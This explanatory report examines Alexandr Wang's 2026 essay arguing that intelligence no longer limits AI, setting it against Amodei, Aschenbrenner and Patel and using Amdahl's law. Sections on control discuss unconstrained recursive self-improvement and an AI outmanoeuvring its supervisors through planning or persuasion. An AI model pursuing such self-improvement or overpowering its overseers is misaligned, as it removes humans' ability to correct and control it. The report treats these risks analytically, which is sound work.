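# Alexandr Wang's argument that raw intelligence is no longer the bottleneck for AI

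## What did Alexandr Wang argue, and when?

Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, published the essay "Superintelligence is Arriving" on the social network X on Sunday 22 November 2026. He argued that AI is already intelligent enough to far outdo people in every field, and that it is now held back by a lack of knowledge particular to each field, connections to the systems where work gets done, and experiments. Wang concluded from this that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, a warning that made the essay famous.

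Wang founded Scale AI, a company that sells AI developers training data made by human workers. He became Meta's first chief AI officer in June 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026). He leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds the company's most advanced systems.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the communities around Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, verified the result. The announcement prompted Wang's essay, which he posted two days later.

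### Terms used in the essay and in the debate

A model here is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on text, code and feedback, with very little of it written by hand. Claude and Meta's Muse are examples. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Once the best models get nearly everything on a benchmark right, the scores no longer distinguish them, and testers move on to something harder.

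An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* in a way that shows how this differs from only answering questions. He first requires what he calls pure intelligence, meaning that the model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He then lists, as a separate property, the interfaces available to a person working remotely, including mouse, keyboard and internet access. Wang was therefore not the first to separate intelligence from the means of using it, but he adds the claim that intelligence is no longer the bottleneck.

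*Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) defines superintelligence loosely as AI with intellect beyond human capability, without specifying how far beyond or at how many things. A stricter definition is AI that greatly surpasses the best humans in practically every field. Wang's argument depends on the strict definition because his claim is about what stands between today's models and AI that is far ahead of people in nearly every field. People in the industry often shorten "artificial superintelligence" to ASI.

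Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round of research. Lin (2026), in *Intelligence as Infrastructure*, describes it as AI that designs better versions of itself. People can still set the goals and approve each new model, or they can have no part in the process. Wang warned of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which nobody restrains the process.

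### The case, in Wang's order

Kanchwala (2026), in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, reports that Wang dates the shift away from raw intelligence as the bottleneck to December 2024, when models began acing the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The article's account of his argument is unusually full, but nearly all of it is paraphrase. The AIME is a contest for strong high-school students. It has fifteen questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark it. Each question supplies everything a contestant needs apart from school mathematics. By late 2026 the contest was no longer much of a test for models. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis' account of its methods, lists the 2025 edition among its "legacy" evaluations.

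Next comes coding, which Wang regards as nearly solved, followed by the emergence of powerful cyber and agentic capabilities, meaning skill at attacking or defending computer systems and at completing long jobs with tools. All of this is Kanchwala's paraphrase. The New Indian Express has a similar version, in which the past two years' advances in coding, cyber capabilities and agents showed that models were becoming more useful across different areas of work. Neither account gives measurements for these steps. "Nearly solved" may also be the reporter's phrase. The wording matters because writing a program that passes a set of tests is a much narrower job than keeping a large company's software running for ten years.

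The sources quote Wang more fully on the Riemann proof. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, quotes him calling the magnitude of the discovery "hard to overstate" and saying the proof was completed "with the help of an alien mind that we don't understand". Kanchwala reports that Wang treats the proof as the clearest sign of a significant change, and that he does not name the people behind it. Giella reports Wang saying that a new era might follow if the proof is verified. The sentences Lichtenberg quotes do not include that condition, and in them Wang refers to a discovery "that we have just witnessed".

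Wang also wrote that building an atomic bomb is "a homework problem compared to the Riemann Hypothesis". His reasoning is that if a model could help settle the hardest problem anyone had set, a shortage of thinking power cannot be what stops it in fields where the thinking is easier. This assumes that problems in different fields can be ranked on one scale of difficulty, which Sola (2026) denies in *Superintelligence*, a French commentary on the essay. Sola points out that a machine can check a formal proof, whereas a health policy has to contend with bodies, institutions and values. Lin, writing about the same proof two weeks later, observes that many scientists outside mathematics, particularly experimentalists, feel very differently from mathematicians about how close superintelligence looks.

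The bomb is a better example for Wang than he may have intended. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to plants for enriching uranium and making plutonium, and comparatively little to theory, so the bomb is a homework problem only if one counts just the theory. Wang now expects something similar in most fields, with ideas fairly cheap and engineering and trials more expensive.

Wang's central claim was that what still holds AI back is "no longer intelligence" but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Lichtenberg quotes these words directly. The claim is often summarized with the phrase "raw intelligence", but there is weaker evidence that Wang used it. The New Indian Express uses the phrase in a paraphrase, and Sola uses the French equivalent in a heading. It is still a useful label for the ability to reason through a well-posed problem when given everything needed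 to solve it, which is roughly what the AIME tests.

The quoted sentence does not define know-how, plumbing or experimentation. Know-how usually means what people learn by practising a trade, much of it never written down. Plumbing is engineers' slang for the unglamorous connections that let software act, such as access to data, permissions and links to older systems. Experimentation means finding things out by trying them, which takes time, equipment and money. The paraphrases fit these readings reasonably well. The New Indian Express lists specialised knowledge, experimentation and practical implementation, while Sola lists context, tools, access to experiments, data and the capacity to act in the real world.

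Lichtenberg, Kanchwala and The New Indian Express all apply Wang's list to the gaps that remain. Wang may also have meant it to explain why models that could ace a school contest in 2024 were of limited use at work. The order of his story would fit that reading, but none of the three reports him saying so. If know-how and plumbing were already the main shortage in 2024, the two years since show how fast people can supply them. Those years reveal much less about the remaining gaps if the early models simply weren't clever enough.

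Wang then applies the same inference, from harder tasks to easier ones, to AI research, where it would have the largest consequences. Models, he wrote, are "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research". By Kanchwala's account, he considers this research far less demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis and expects models both to automate it and to improve themselves in clearly superhuman ways. This is a forecast, whereas his phrase "no longer intelligence" describes the present. If intelligence has stopped being the obstacle in every field, models should already be intelligent enough to automate AI research. Perhaps Wang thinks they will be so soon that the difference doesn't matter. Sola reads the whole essay as a projection rather than a description of the current situation.

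Kanchwala reports that Wang also expects AI to become the greatest contributor to progress across nearly every field, and to speed up research in biology, weapons and economics. This expectation rests on Wang's premise that the scientific and technical problems of making models more capable are "likely" solved, as Kanchwala reports it. *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026) reports the premise with a similar hedge, saying that the hardest part of building systems smarter than humans is "probably" done.

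### What he concluded about control

If only practical obstacles remain, and AI can do the research that removes them, people no longer set the pace by default. Wang wrote that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over self-improvement with no constraints, and, as Giella quotes him, "equally hard" to imagine it with a superintelligence a thousand times smarter and more capable than people in every field. In Kanchwala's summary, nearly every field could then speed up beyond what people can understand or monitor. Wang criticized as "lazy thinking" the view that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem left is doing it safely, a view he says he has noticed inside the AI industry. He argued that society should refuse a "handover" to AI and that companies should build technology that gives all people greater agency, which will probably require the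 whole industry to leave its "default path". He said the next year would be decisive. After the backlash, he restated his position by saying, "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable".

### Reception

The essay had more than 8 million views within half a day, according to a count by the technology site The Next Web that Lichtenberg cites, and people responded overwhelmingly to the warning. Jon Favreau, once Barack Obama's chief speechwriter, called it "madness", with an expletive, and wanted elected officials to stop the leading AI companies from handing control to machines. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly asked how many more such warnings it would take to get an all-hands-on-deck reaction. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, argued for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and Faisal reports that lawmakers were quoting Wang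 in support of a ban within hours. Headlines also focused on the warning. Sunil (2026), in *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, led with the potential loss of human control, while The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) led with what the coming year might bring. The claim about know-how, plumbing and experimentation, on which the warning rests, got far less attention. Sola was an exception, objecting that nobody has demonstrated an unlimited loop of self-improvement and that laboratories still depend on energy, chips, relevant data and money.

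### Wang's interests

Wang is well informed but has a lot at stake, and his interests don't all favor the same conclusion. His former company, Scale AI, pays people to produce and label the examples that models learn from, and that work stays valuable if domain-specific knowledge is scarce. Meta also benefits, because it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI in June 2025 for a 49% stake, as Lichtenberg reports. These interests don't make the claim false, and someone who spent years selling training data would also be well placed to notice where models still lack it.

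Meta expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, largely for AI infrastructure. It has raised the low end of that range in every quarterly report since January, when it was $115 billion. This spending is easier for shareholders to accept if superintelligence is close, but they might reasonably wonder why Meta should spend so much on making models smarter if intelligence is no longer what is missing. One answer is that the same data centres can also run experiments and serve customers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has called on all laboratories, including Meta's, to devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving people and customers and to use less of it for self-improvement. That would restrain self-improvement, and it would also suit Meta, which already has billions of users to serve.

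The warning itself is harder to explain as salesmanship. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argued for "delivering superintelligence to everyone" without central control. He also wrote that he was surprised to find the talk among AI developers so "filled with doom". Three months later, politicians who want to outlaw superintelligence were quoting Wang, his AI chief at Meta. In his replies, Wang defended Meta's record, saying that it had delayed the launch of its Muse model for months and was investing more in safety every day. Kanchwala notes that Wang does not say in his own essay whether Meta's approach is part of the "default path" that he wants the industry to leave.

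## What does it mean to say that intelligence is no longer the bottleneck?

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits the speed of a whole process. If an airport has four runways but only one open passport desk, adding a fifth runway won't get passengers home any sooner. Wang's claim that intelligence is no longer the bottleneck for AI can mean several things, some of which are much easier to support than others.

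### The argument, step by step

The press accounts of the essay support roughly this reconstruction:

1. AI has helped to settle a problem as hard as any that people have set, the Riemann Hypothesis.
2. No other field, AI research included, demands harder thinking than that.
3. So a lack of intelligence isn't what keeps AI from greatly surpassing people in every field.
4. What keeps it from doing so is a lack of domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation.
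5. People, or AI itself, can supply these quickly.
6. So AI will soon greatly surpass people in every field.

Wang states or plainly implies all of this except the claim that the missing inputs can arrive quickly, which he doesn't argue for in any of the reports. The conclusion doesn't follow without that claim. For example, a country that lacked only trained surgeons would still need more than a decade to train them.

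Wang comes closest to defending the claim in a sentence Sunil quotes, where he calls the "scientific and technical problems on capability progress" likely solved. If he is right, nobody needs a fundamentally new idea to keep making models better, but we still don't know how long the remaining work will take. Engineers knew how to run a factory on electric motors by the 1890s, but American manufacturers didn't get half of their mechanical power from them until about 1920. The speaker in the talk *What will be left for us to work on?* expects something similar with AI. He describes structural adaptation, in which people reorganize their work around a technology, as the fourth and slowest phase of adoption. He thinks it takes decades and hasn't really started even in software engineering, where people adopted coding agents relatively early.

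Slow adaptation is weaker evidence against Wang than it looks, because he is talking about AI surpassing people at the work itself, which could happen in one laboratory or test office long before most companies reorganize. It counts more heavily against his expectation that AI will become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field, because that depends on people using AI.

Wang could also cite the last two years of progress in programming. Programming is a favorable case, though, because a programmer can often test a change in seconds, while a hospital needs much longer to test a new drug.

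### Know-how, plumbing and experimentation in a bakery

Suppose a brilliant chemist takes a job in a bakery. The oven runs hot at the back, and the dough needs a little less water in humid weeks. The head baker knows both things by feel and has never written this know-how down.

The chemist also needs a key to the storeroom, an account with the flour supplier and a password for the ordering system. Setting these up requires no insight, but without them the chemist can't even buy flour.

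Finding out whether the regular customers would buy a rye loaf with seaweed in it takes experimentation, because nobody can deduce the answer from chemistry. Somebody has to bake the loaf and put it on the shelf for a few weeks, and the dough will take all night to rise no matter how clever the baker is.

The chemist has enough raw intelligence in each case, but the remedies take very different amounts of time. The owner can hand over the keys in an hour, while learning the feel of the dough might take months of working beside the head baker. AI has a large advantage in this kind of learning, though not in making dough rise faster, because a developer can copy a trained model. Once one copy has learned how the oven behaves, the others can have that knowledge too, whereas each new human apprentice has to start again.

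Wang's categories are also rough, and some obstacles fit more than one. The head baker's feel for dough comes from thousands of small experiments, and a model with access to twenty years of the bakery's records might learn some of it without baking anything.

A more serious worry is that "know-how" could come to mean whatever models still get wrong, in which case no evidence could count against Wang's claim. A fair test would be to give a model the documents, tools and trial results that a competent practitioner has, and see whether it can do the job. If it still fails, it lacks something else, and intelligence is an obvious candidate.

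Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, concluded that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra has the intelligence but is a step back on many forms of usefulness, and he mostly kept using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He presumably gave the two models similar work and similar access, so plumbing is unlikely to explain the difference. Know-how might explain it, if the term includes things like judging what a user wants. This is one reviewer's impression of one model, but it suggests that an intelligent model can fall short for reasons that aren't obviously on Wang's list.

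### Three readings of the claim

The most modest reading, which this report calls sufficiency, is that today's models are intelligent enough for most tasks and could do them as well as people if somebody supplied the know-how, the access and the experimental results.

Saying that an input is no longer the bottleneck usually means that adding more of it would achieve little if everything else stayed the same (the "low returns" reading). People may also take Wang to be predicting that the other gaps will soon close (the "fast closure" reading).

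Sufficiency and low returns are easy to confuse because both seem to imply that smarter models are pointless. A competent lawyer is intelligent enough to handle a case, but a better lawyer might still have a better chance of winning, so intelligence can be sufficient while the returns to more of it are high. The reverse is true of chaotic systems, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei argues that even an extremely powerful AI generally could predict such a system only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today. The returns to more intelligence are low in this case, even though no amount of it is enough for a long forecast.

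Wang's statements depend on different readings of the claim. His comparison of the atomic bomb to a homework problem assumes only sufficiency. His central sentence, that the obstacles are "no longer intelligence", assumes a more demanding form of sufficiency because, by Kanchwala's account, Wang is describing the gaps that remain before AI greatly surpasses people in every field. Matching a typical professional at most tasks wouldn't be enough. Because the sentence is about a bottleneck, it also implies low returns to more intelligence, at least for now.

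Wang's claim that models are "clearly going to be intelligent enough" to automate AI research concerns one field at some point in the future, so it could be true even if models must first become smarter. His claims that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the next year will be decisive depend on removing the other bottlenecks quickly. So does his expectation that AI will speed up research in biology and other fields, since clever ideas alone don't speed up a laboratory very much.

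Many people in AI expect self-improving AI, superintelligence and a transformed world, all soon. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, published the same day as Wang's essay, Williams (2026) points out that each of these expectations combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. Someone could accept Wang's diagnosis that obstacles other than intelligence now matter most, but reject his headline because they think removing those obstacles will take thirty years.

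### A worked example

Amdahl's law shows how much faster thinking can help when experiments don't speed up with it. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation is worth only as much as the remaining part allows. If a share p of the original time becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a research project takes ten months, with six months of thinking and four months of experiments that don't overlap. These numbers are invented.

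| What changes | Thinking (months) | Experiments (months) | Total (months) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Thinking 10 times faster | 0.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Thinking infinitely fast | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Experiments 3 times faster | 6.0 | 1.3 | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| Thinking 10 times and experiments 3 times faster | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| Thinking 10 times faster and half as many experiments | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

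Making thinking ten times faster gives an overall speed-up of 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Infinitely fast thinking would raise it only to 2.5, because the four months of experiments remain. If thinking is ten times faster and the experiments also run three times faster, the overall speed-up is about 5.2.

The bottleneck moves as the project speeds up. At the start, thinking takes most of the time, so a manager who could speed up only one thing should choose thinking. Once thinking is ten times faster, it takes only 13% of the remaining time. Doubling its speed again would make the project about 7% faster, while doubling the speed of the experiments would make it about 77% faster. This supports Wang's argument, because if models have become much better at thinking, one would expect the main shortage to be elsewhere and practitioners to complain about access and laboratory time.

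It is also a reason to be cautious about his timetable. In the example, unlimited thinking shortens a project from ten months to four. That's a big improvement, but people could still follow research at that speed, and he fears research too fast for anyone to follow. Even if thinking took no time, a hundredfold speed-up would require cutting the experiments from four months to about three days.

The formula leaves out two ways intelligence can matter more. It treats smarter thinking as faster thinking, but there are some problems that less intelligent thinkers would never solve, however long they had. The Riemann Hypothesis may be one, and working faster might not have helped the people who tried to prove it. The formula also keeps the number of experiments fixed, but a better scientist often needs fewer. In the last row of the table, better choices halve the number of experiments, which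 raises the speed-up from 2.2 to 3.8 even though the laboratory is no faster.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Wang's diagnosis has at least two well-known predecessors, both from 2024. In June of that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay forecasting rapid progress towards superintelligence. He attributed progress to more computing power, more efficient algorithms and what he called "unhobbling". He argued that models learn impressive raw abilities, but silly handicaps prevent people from getting much use out of them. Developers can remove these handicaps by training models on human feedback, letting them write out their reasoning before they answer, and giving them tools. They can also build a scaffold, software around a model that supplies things like memory and instructions.

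Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had the raw intelligence for a good part of many people's jobs. He compared it to a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes earlier. This is close to Wang's picture of a mind that is clever enough but knows nothing about the company and has no login. But Aschenbrenner expected raw intelligence to keep rising alongside the unhobbling, while Wang now says intelligence isn't what is missing.

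The comparison also shows that the boundary between intelligence and unhobbling is unclear. Aschenbrenner classed written-out reasoning as unhobbling, as though it only released intelligence the models already had. By Wang's account, intelligence stopped being the bottleneck when models began acing the AIME in December 2024, and they did that by reasoning at length before answering. Wang's account therefore treats as a gain in intelligence what Aschenbrenner treated as the removal of a handicap. If the boundary can move that far, the claim that the remaining gaps lie on one side of it is less informative than it seems.

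Amodei took a more economic approach in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists speak of the marginal returns to labor, land or capital, meaning how much extra output one more unit of an input brings. He gave the example of an air force, which gains little from recruiting pilots if it has no planes left for them to fly. He proposed treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon.

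He then listed five things that could limit what intelligence achieves:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and experiments often have to follow one another
- a need for data, as in particle physics, where ingenious theorists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them
- intrinsic complexity, as with chaotic systems
- constraints from humans, including laws, habits and the requirements for clinical trials
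- physical laws, such as the speed of light

Wang's list only partly overlaps with Amodei's. Experimentation covers most of what Amodei says about data and the speed of the world, and some plumbing is a human constraint, because a person has to grant access. Know-how has no obvious counterpart in Amodei's list, because the "powerful AI" he imagines already works at computers with more skill than the most capable people. Wang's list includes nothing that corresponds to intrinsic complexity or physical laws. This makes it look more hopeful, since people could in principle supply everything on it.

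Amodei thought returns to intelligence were high in biology, at least for the handful of discoveries that drive most of the progress, such as new ways to measure or edit living things. He gave three reasons, which are worth checking in any field. First, a few researchers make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Second, the discoveries often could have come much earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but by his account it took another 25 years for people to realize they could use it to edit genes. Third, many of the projects were small and scrappy, so money can't have been the main obstacle. He guessed that more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more.

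If Amodei is right about this, intelligence was still scarce in biology in 2024, even though experiments were slow. A defender of Wang could reply that today's models have supplied the missing intelligence. But supporting that claim would take evidence from biology, which a proof in mathematics doesn't provide.

### Why would a smarter system matter?

Wang seems to contradict himself when he writes that the obstacles are no longer intelligence, but then worries about a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". If intelligence isn't scarce, it is unclear why much more of it would change so much. In the worked example, going from thinking ten times faster to thinking a thousand times faster shortens the project from 4.6 months to just over 4.0. That saves about two and a half weeks, which is too little to explain how humans could lose control of the world.

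The words "and more capable" are part of the answer. Wang may be describing a system that already has the know-how, connections and experimental results, which would remove the contradiction by assuming that the gaps have closed. But the number would then explain little of the danger, which would come largely from closing the gaps.

A better reply is that intelligence may itself produce the missing inputs. A sufficiently capable model could interview a company's staff to work out its unwritten rules, and do some of the integration work by writing software that connects two old databases. It could also choose more informative experiments or design faster equipment. Amodei made this argument two years before Wang. He expected other factors to limit AI heavily at first, but less over time as AI found ways around many of them, though never all. For instance, AI might develop methods that let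 biologists learn from cells in a dish what they now have to learn from live animals.

This reply supports the warning but weakens the slogan, because if a smarter model could supply its own know-how and plumbing, then today's lack of them is partly a lack of intelligence. Wang could resolve this by saying when each claim applies. Extra intelligence may bring little this year, with laboratories and company systems as they are, but a great deal once models are smart enough to rebuild them. That view is coherent and roughly the same as Amodei's. However, the reports don't show Wang saying when the change would come, and his warning about the next year depends on it coming soon.

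A smarter system is also worrying because it could outcompete people. Amdahl's law is about how quickly a job gets done, but someone can win a contest by doing the job better. A slightly stronger chess player can win most games without playing any faster. If an AI and its supervisors wanted different things, a modest advantage in planning or persuasion might be enough for the AI to prevail, even while both sides waited for the same slow experiments. Wang's fears about control could therefore be justified even if greater intelligence did little to speed up laboratory research.

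Amodei drew a calmer conclusion about self-improvement from similar premises. In a footnote he wrote that AI would probably help create more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine because the marginal returns to intelligence decrease. He expected models to keep getting smarter quickly, but other factors to eventually limit what this achieved. He has become less calm since 2024, and Sunil notes that he has called for a global AI slowdown. But the footnote shows that "intelligence is no longer the bottleneck" can just as well be a reason to expect a gradual transition. Whether it is depends on how fast the other inputs can grow.

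### Is learning on the job intelligence or know-how?

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gave a different account of what models lack in his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools to help produce his show. They did short language tasks passably but didn't get better with practice as a human employee would. He thinks raw intellect matters less to people's usefulness than their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they work.

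Patel illustrated this with saxophone lessons. A child normally blows into the instrument, hears the result and adjusts. In his analogy, each student instead gets only one attempt. After the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from the notes. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. Patel thought people were trying to teach models their jobs in much the same way, by rewriting the instructions.

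The saxophone example may support Wang less than it first seems to. The feel for a saxophone is clearly know-how, and Patel explicitly says that raw intellect isn't the main thing, but know-how is different from the ability to acquire it. When a baker moves to a new bakery, some of her know-how no longer applies, but she soon picks up more. If a model can't do that, it lacks the ability to acquire know-how, and this starts to look like a limit on its intelligence.

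Wang's claim depends on whether intelligence includes the ability to learn. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines full artificial general intelligence as performing essentially all human cognitive tasks at the level of top experts or better, and also acquiring new skills and transferring abilities to new domains. By that standard, a model that doesn't learn on the job isn't intelligent enough yet, and Wang's claim is false for any work that requires such learning. If intelligence means only reasoning with all the necessary information supplied, his claim can still hold, because someone else has done the learning and given the model the result.

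The problem remains under the narrower definition, though, because people would have to supply new know-how for each job, and again whenever the job changed. That would be slow and expensive across a whole economy, which would count against fast closure rather than sufficiency. So the choice of definition determines which part of Wang's argument the problem weakens, but has little bearing on how soon AI can do the work.

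The best answer to Patel is that a model might not have to learn like an apprentice if it arrives already knowing more than most apprentices ever learn. A developer can train know-how from thousands of workplaces into a single model, and the model can consult long notes from its earlier work. Patel was also writing about the models of mid-2025, and agents have become far better at long jobs since then. But evidence that an agent can finish a long job doesn't settle whether it would do the tenth such job better because of the previous nine.

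Patel argued that if copies of a model worked throughout the economy and could pool what each had learned, they might quickly amount to a superintelligence without any further advance in algorithms. This is a version of Wang's conclusion, because it also treats know-how as what is scarce. But Patel's scenario depends on models being able to learn in this way, which they couldn't do when he wrote and which he expected to take years.

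### Does intelligence come in amounts?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to speak of more or less intelligence. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, the writer Mike Brock (2026) argues that no one has justified this assumption. He criticizes Aschenbrenner for grading successive models from preschooler to smart high schooler, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Brock argues that both take for granted a single scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of intelligence.

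Brock borrows his test from the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that the amounts of a quantity must be orderable and that larger amounts must be made up of smaller ones. Length passes this test because a three-metre plank is as long as a one-metre plank and a two-metre plank laid end to end. IQ fails it because a score gives a person's position relative to the average of a reference group, on a scale with no zero, so a score of 140 isn't twice the intelligence of a score of 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, but diamond, the next step up, is about four times as hard as corundum.

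The classic reply, as Brock acknowledges, comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who found in 1904 that children who scored high on one mental test usually scored high on others. He inferred that a common factor, later known as g, lay behind all the results. If he was right, general intelligence exists and "smarter" means something. However, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer, writing in Cato Unbound (2007), points out that Spearman began by asking whether a single dimension could explain the correlations and found that it could not. The correlations are real, but they don't reduce all mental abilities to one dimension. They also come from people, and a model trained very differently needn't show the same pattern.

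The lack of a unit of intelligence hardly weakens the sufficiency claim, because one can test whether a model can do a particular job by giving it everything it needs and having it try. The claim of low returns can also be tested without a unit. An employer can swap a model for one that does better on hard problems and see whether the work improves.

The inference from the Riemann Hypothesis to everything else is more vulnerable. Sunil quotes Wang saying that the breakthrough dwarfed any human achievement in "sheer intellectual might", and the argument requires that whoever can do the hardest thing can do the easier ones. This requires only a ranking of intelligence, not amounts of it, just as a mineral that scratches topaz will scratch everything softer. So Brock's point about adding up amounts doesn't undermine the inference. Turkheimer's point about dimensions threatens it much more, because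 if mathematics and, say, negotiation draw on partly separate abilities, being the best in the world at one gives no guarantee about the other. Sola raises the same objection, and Turkheimer's version draws on a century of psychology.

The phrase "1000x smarter" is the weakest part of Wang's claim, because nobody has defined a unit of smartness. Wang could use measurable quantities instead. Amodei, for example, describes millions of copies of a model, each working at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. Those numbers are alarming enough, but they measure the amount and speed of thinking, so Amdahl's law applies to them. In the worked example, even unlimited thinking left four months of experiments to run.

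## What held back the models of late 2024, and what changed in coding?

Wang places the turning point in December 2024, when OpenAI had the best published scores on the AIME. OpenAI released o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, on 5 December and announced its successor, o3, on 20 December. It reported that o1 got about 83% of the 2024 questions right and that o3 got 96.7%, missing one of the 30 questions on that year's two exams. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May and which answered without reasoning at length first, got about 12%.

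The new models were less impressive at ordinary software work. OpenAI also tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Software engineers who reviewed the tasks thought about nine in ten would take less than an hour to fix. o1 fixed 49% of the problems and o3 fixed 72%.

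Real projects were harder still. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers, who mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had sped them up by about 20%. METR listed unwritten knowledge of the projects among the likely reasons for the slowdown. It later had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from such projects on its own. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to merge without further work because of problems like thin documentation and missing tests.

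These failures fit Wang's list fairly well. The models lacked the maintainers' knowledge of the projects, and o1 couldn't browse the web or run code when it first appeared in ChatGPT. But the failures would also fit a model that wasn't intelligent enough to keep track of a large program. AI companies' work over the next two years helps to distinguish between these explanations.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

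Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a recipe for it in January 2025 with its R1 model. The model writes several attempts at a problem with a known answer, and a program marks each attempt right (1) or wrong (0). The program then compares each mark r with the others in the group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training raises the probability of the text in attempts with a positive A and lowers it for attempts with a negative A. Suppose two attempts out of eight are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, none differs from the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem. AI companies therefore need a huge supply of problems that their models can solve some of the time.

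DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, this way without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71% during training. This looks like a straightforward gain in raw intelligence, because nobody connected the model to anything or taught it workplace habits.

Some researchers doubt that it is a gain at all. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University gave models up to hundreds of tries at each problem, before and after this kind of training. The trained models did better with one try, but with enough tries the original models solved more problems. On this view, the training makes a model reliably find solutions that it could already find by luck. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied that longer training on more varied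 tasks taught their model to solve some problems that the original never solved in any number of tries.

Whether training mostly made existing abilities reliable hardly matters to somebody who needs a bug fixed, since a solution that turns up once in 300 tries is of little use without an easy way to recognize it. It matters more for Wang's account of the history, because if it's true, the models of 2024 already had more intelligence than they showed, and his early date is more plausible.

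Programming suits this method because a computer can run a program and check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics. It also notes that reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that progress on several measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

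### Context, tools and scaffolds

A model's context is the text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The limit for o1 was 200,000 tokens. By early 2026 several companies sold models that accepted a million, enough for around 100,000 lines of code. Longer context mostly gives a model more access to know-how that someone has already written down, such as design notes, old bug reports and the code itself. It doesn't help with anything that people know but never recorded. The projects in METR's trial averaged over a million lines, too many to fit in that context, so an agent still has to search for the relevant files and keep notes. Finding the one line that matters among 100,000 also takes some intelligence, and models can get better at it with training.

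Tools let a model act on what it reads. A coding agent can open a file, search a project, run a command and install a missing library. Tools are the clearest case of plumbing, but in software they also let the model experiment. The agent changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error and tries again, often within a minute. A contestant sitting the AIME has to get the answer right by thought alone, whereas a programmer with a test suite can learn from many failed attempts.

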